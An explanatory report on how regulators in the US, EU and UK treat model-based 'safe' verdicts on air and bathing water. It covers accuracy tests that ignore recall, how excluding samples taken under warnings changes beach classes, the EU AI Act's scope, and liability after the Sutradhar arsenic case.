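Under the US Clean Air Act, EPA classifies areas as meeting a limit, violating it or "unclassifiable". For PM2.5, it bases a finding of violation on three years of readings from reference monitors. Models help EPA decide how far the violating area extends, and states use them to show that their clean-up plans will work. But a satellite-based estimate above the 9 µg/m³ limit does not by itself change an unmonitored county's status.

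A model's "safe" verdict has more legal weight when a company wants to build a large new plant. The company must show in advance that its emissions won't push air pollution over a limit. Since the plant's emissions can't be measured yet, the company uses a dispersion model, which calculates how wind will spread them. EPA controls model quality mainly by prescribing which models applicants may use.

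The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2881 on ambient air quality and cleaner air for Europe* (2024) gives models a larger role. Member states must write it into national law by 11 December 2026, and it replaces two older directives the next day. What a model may do depends on how polluted a zone is:

- If PM2.5 averages more than 5 µg/m³ a year, the state must use fixed monitors and may add models.
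- If the zone is above 5 but within the legal limits, the state may reduce the minimum number of monitors by up to half, provided that models or simpler measurements fill in. For a zone of over six million people, the minimum can fall from eight PM2.5 monitors to four.
- If the zone is below 5, a model alone is enough.

In the cleanest zones, a model's "safe" verdict can be the official assessment, with no monitor to check it against. The annual limit is 25 µg/m³ now and 10 from 2030, so if a model estimates a level below 5, the true level would have to be more than double the estimate to exceed even the later limit. But where a state has less than five years of data, it may use models to help decide which zones are below 5. A model that underestimates wood smoke in a valley could then help exempt that valley from monitoring. The directive reduces this risk by having states combine the model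 with short measurement campaigns in the places and season where pollution is probably worst.

The directive also addresses some of the gaps that researchers found in American monitoring. It bars routine instrument maintenance during pollution peaks, and member states may not normally move a monitor that has recorded a breach in the past three years. If a zone needs only one monitor, that monitor must be at a hotspot.

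The United Kingdom also compares measured and modelled concentrations with its legal limits every year, according to Defra's *UK air quality supplementary modelling assessment for 2024*.

### Can a model pass the European test and miss every peak?

The directive's test compares a model's error at each monitor with an allowance for uncertainty:

quality indicator = RMSE / √(U² + (k × U)²)

U is the permitted uncertainty of the monitor's reading, and k is how many times larger the model's uncertainty may be. The indicator must be 1 or less at no fewer than 90% of the monitors. In a network of 20, the model can therefore fail at two monitors, and those could be the ones at the two hotspots.

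For daily PM2.5, k is 2.5, so the permitted error is √(1 + 2.5²), or about 2.7, times U. Above 25 µg/m³, U is 25% of the reading, so the permitted error is about 67% of the reading. If the reading is 40 µg/m³, a prediction of 14 would be within the permitted error. Below 25 µg/m³, U falls gradually to 3 µg/m³ at zero.

The test pools errors over the whole year instead of applying this allowance to each day, which favours a model that is right on ordinary days. From 2030, PM2.5 may exceed a daily average of 25 µg/m³ on no more than 18 days a year. Suppose a monitor reads 8 µg/m³ on 345 days and 40 µg/m³ on 20 smoky days, which breaches the limit. A model that predicts 8 µg/m³ every day would show no breach.

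| | Monitor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Days above 25 µg/m³ | 20 | 0 |
| Within the daily limit? | No | Yes |
| Annual average (µg/m³) | 9.8 | 8.0 |

The model's RMSE is 7.5 µg/m³ and the pooled allowance is 12.3 µg/m³, so the daily indicator is 0.61. The annual average has a separate test, where k is 1.7 and U is about 3 µg/m³. The error is 1.8 µg/m³ and the allowance is 5.9 µg/m³, so the annual indicator is 0.30. The model passes both tests although its recall is zero.

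Real air varies more on ordinary days than in this example, so a constant prediction would usually score worse. The example still shows that the test doesn't measure recall. According to the directive, its uncertainty percentages exclude the added uncertainty in counting days above a limit.

### What happens when the model and the monitor disagree

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1208* (2026) adds a rule specifically for false negatives, but it applies only from 30 June 2028. Together with the directive, it covers four situations in the area that a monitor represents:

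| | Monitor shows a breach | Monitor shows no breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Model shows a breach** | The state must use the model's result | The state may leave the modelled breach unreported |
| **Model shows no breach** | The state may not use the model's result, and must assess whether the model needs a review | The state may use the model's result |

This check would catch the constant model in the example, because the monitor recorded too many smoky days. If the state decides a review is necessary, it must complete the review within a year of the model run and establish whether the model is fit for purpose. The state makes that decision itself, and the rule sets no number of misses after which the state must stop using the model elsewhere.

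The area a monitor represents includes places where the annual average is within 15% of the level at the monitor, or within 1 µg/m³ if that is more. States may use a model to find these places. If the level at a monitor is 9.5 µg/m³, its area can include places with levels from about 8.1 to 10.9 µg/m³. A neighbourhood with a modelled level of 10.8 µg/m³ would be over the 2030 limit of 10, but the state could leave it unreported because it counts as part of the monitor's area.

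If a model shows a breach in a place that no monitor covers, the state can either measure there for at least a year or accept the breach as real. A state that has reduced its number of monitors must measure. But if the model wrongly shows clean air in such a place, the rules don't require anyone to check. The American lead-pipe rule, by contrast, requires utilities to inspect a random sample of the lines they have listed as safe.

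The decision improves the testing of models that blend simulations with monitor readings. States must judge each model only on readings it did not use, where possible by withholding one monitor at a time. Like other tests that withhold stations, this may overstate the model's accuracy if the withheld monitor has close neighbours.

### Missed warnings and the right to compensation

The European Union's directive also covers short-term warnings. When the measured daily average of PM2.5 exceeds 50 µg/m³, the state must take steps to inform the public, within a few hours if possible. The same duty applies "where appropriate" when a model predicts that pollution will exceed that threshold.

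The accuracy test does not apply to these thresholds, so a forecasting system can trigger public warnings without having passed that test. States must report when pollution exceeded a threshold and for how long, but not whether the forecast had predicted it. Anyone with both these reports and the past forecasts could calculate the recall, which is the share of those events that the system predicted.

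People whose health suffers from air pollution gain a right to compensation, but only if an authority intentionally or negligently broke the rules on drawing up clean-up plans or emergency plans. The article does not list the duty to warn the public or the rules on models. A resident with asthma who went running because of a wrong forecast therefore could not claim compensation under it on that basis alone, although national law might allow a claim.

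Challenging the monitoring network may be more practical. Residents with a sufficient interest, and environmental groups, can ask a court to review the number and location of monitors. They could argue that a model's clean result cannot replace a monitor that the law requires.

### How a forecast can change a beach's class

English bathing waters are classified each year as Excellent, Good, Sufficient or Poor, based on samples from four bathing seasons. The system comes from the EU's Bathing Water Directive of 2006, which the UK adopted through regulations in 2013 and kept after leaving the EU. Both the directive and the regulations allow authorities to leave out certain samples taken during "short-term pollution", meaning contamination that has an identifiable cause and should pass within about three days.

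In England, the Environment Agency forecasts pollution at bathing waters from weather, tides and other data, according to its *Bathing water classifications and short-term pollution* (2024). When the risk is high, it advises people not to bathe. The advice appears on its Swimfo website and on signs at the beach. The agency may disregard a sample taken during a warning if it has confirmed that the local authority displayed a dated sign. The regulations allow it to disregard up to 15% of samples, and in 2023 it disregarded about 3% of those eligible.

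Even so few samples make a large difference at the bottom of the scale. The agency recalculated the classes with the missing samples restored:

| Bathing waters rated Poor | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official class | 12 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| All samples counted | 16 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 22 | 26 |

In 2021, 12 of the 16 waters that would have been rated Poor received a better rating. Over the eight years, the official lists contain 75 Poor ratings instead of 138.

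The effect is large because the class depends on the high end of the counts. For the Sufficient class, the formula takes the logarithm of each count and estimates the level that 90% of samples should stay below:

90th percentile = 10^(mean + 1.282 × standard deviation)

At a coastal beach, this must not exceed 185 enterococci per 100 ml, and there is a separate limit for E. coli. Suppose a hypothetical beach has 76 ordinary samples, whose logarithms average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and four samples at 3,000 after heavy rain. The result depends on how many of the four rainy days the forecast caught:

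| Polluted samples covered by a warning and left out | 90th percentile | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 138 | Sufficient |
| 3 of 4 | 168 | Sufficient |
| 2 of 4 | 199 | Poor |
| 0 of 4 | 271 | Poor |

The forecast's recall determines the class, even though the water is the same in every row. A false negative counts against the beach because a sample taken without a warning stays in the record. This rewards better forecasts, but also more frequent warnings. The 15% cap limits how far anyone could exploit that.

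Combe Martin in Devon, which fell from Good to Sufficient in 2025, is a similar case. According to Surfers Against Sewage's *Bathing water classifications 2025* (2025), the agency left out four samples taken during pollution alerts, which contained the season's highest bacteria counts. The group calculates that including them would put the beach well within the Poor class.

The Environment Agency's *Explaining how bathing waters are monitored, warnings issued and results published* (2024) defends leaving out samples taken during a warning on the grounds that they do not reflect the water most people bathe in. This is reasonable if the class is meant to describe the risk to people who follow the warnings. But the agency also uses the classes to inform decisions about reducing pollution in the long term, and for that purpose, leaving out the samples hides recurring pollution that is predictable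 enough to forecast.

### How accurate are the beach forecasts?

The Environment Agency reports how many samples it left out in 2023, but not how often its forecasts missed polluted water. It should be possible to calculate this from its open data, because Swimfo publishes every sample and marks those taken during a warning. Recall would be the share of samples with high readings that were taken during a warning. Most sites are sampled only once a week, so an estimate for a single beach would be very uncertain. Pooling many beaches over several seasons would help.

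The lack of a published recall matters more as the weather changes. In *Forecasting bathing water quality in the UK*, Krupska, Speight and colleagues (2024) report that such forecasts commonly use linear regression, while simpler ones only check whether rain or river flow has passed a threshold. They expect more wrongly forecast failures as short, intense summer storms become more common, because it is hard to predict when and where these storms will occur. One of the five authors works for the Environment Agency.

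Many sites have no forecast, so the absence of a predicted warning there is not evidence either way about that day's water. In 2023, the Environment Agency made daily forecasts at 171 of England's 424 designated waters. England had 464 designated waters by July 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Get the most out of a visit to a beach, lake or river* (2026). In Wales, forecasting models run at 16 of 112 sites, and Swansea Bay has a separate model, according to Natural Resources Wales' *How our Pollution Risk Forecasting helps you enjoy Wales bathing waters safely*.

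An expert review in Southern Water's *Appendix A1 Water Quality Report* examined Beachbuoy, the water company's online service about sewage releases near beaches. The review, which was not an official inquiry, called for a testing programme to prove Beachbuoy's predictions of enterococci, with a design approved by regulators. It also warned that the usual laboratory method for compliance samples is too imprecise for this.

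### Does the EU AI Act cover these models?

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water or certain other services. Its preamble describes such components as systems, such as water pressure monitors, that directly protect infrastructure or people's health and safety but are not necessary for the service to function.

A machine-learning model that closes a drinking-water intake when it predicts contamination would probably qualify. A model that estimates which pipes contain lead is a harder case, because it informs an inventory and a replacement plan instead of protecting the supply directly. A smoke forecast falls outside this category, and so does a beach nowcast, because bathing water is not water supply. A simple regression might not count as AI under the Act's definition.

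For a system that does qualify, the provider must manage its risks, use suitable and representative data, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The instructions for use must include the accuracy and how it was measured. The Act sets no minimum recall, so a provider could state an overall accuracy of 96% for a model that never detects contamination. The duty to identify and reduce risks to health would make that hard to defend.

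None of these duties applies in December 2026. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### The groundwater survey that left out arsenic

Someone who falls ill after trusting a "safe" verdict may find it difficult to sue whoever produced it, as a British case over drinking water in Bangladesh shows. The case concerned a field survey, not a machine-learning model.

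The British Geological Survey, part of the Natural Environment Research Council, reported on groundwater in Bangladesh in 1992. According to Casemine's *Sutradhar v. Natural Environment Research Council*, the survey tested for 31 elements but not for arsenic. Binod Sutradhar, a carpenter, claimed that the report led the health authorities to believe the water was safe, and that he was poisoned as a result. Another 699 villagers suffered the same harm, according to *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a legal commentary.

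The claim never reached a full trial. *Binod Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* records that the Court of Appeal rejected it in 2004, with one of three judges dissenting. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, dismissed Sutradhar's appeal in July 2006. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the question was whether he had a reasonable prospect of success.

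English courts recognised a duty of care only if the harm was foreseeable, the two sides had a close enough relationship ("proximity"), and a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Thompsons Solicitors' *Hopeless claim for arsenic poisoning* reports that a claim against surveyors over arsenic in well water failed on all three. Nobody knew that the wells contained arsenic. The surveyors had no arrangement with those who provided the water, and without one it would have been unfair to impose a duty on them.

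Even if the surveyors had owed Sutradhar a duty of care, he would have struggled to prove carelessness. According to *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, the report did not claim to be a "certificate of the potability of drinking water", and the prevailing view was that testing for arsenic was unnecessary. *Poisoned Wells* describes the authorities' reliance on the report as reasonable and foreseeable. That is compatible with the ruling on harm, because the surveyors could have expected people to rely on the report without themselves suspecting that the water contained arsenic.

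The reasoning in Sutradhar's case would probably protect researchers who publish a pollution map for general use. A resident who treats an unshaded square on the map as proof of clean air is in much the same position as Sutradhar, especially if the map never covered the pollutant that caused the harm. Now that the arsenic hazard is known, a survey of Bangladeshi wells that left it out would be much harder to defend as careful work, but a claimant would still have to show proximity.

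A water utility that tells a household its pipe contains no lead is in a weaker position than the surveyors were, because it gives its verdict to a known customer and supplies the water that runs through the pipe. A company that sold the utility the model is further removed from the household and would more probably be liable to the utility under their contract.

Beach forecasts fall somewhere in between. The agency addresses bathers at a named beach, but it does not supply the water, and the absence of a warning does not certify that the water is safe. A swimmer would also have to prove that the agency was careless. A single false negative does not prove this, because even a good model misses some polluted days. The swimmer's case would be much stronger if the agency knew its model missed most polluted days and still told people the water was safe.
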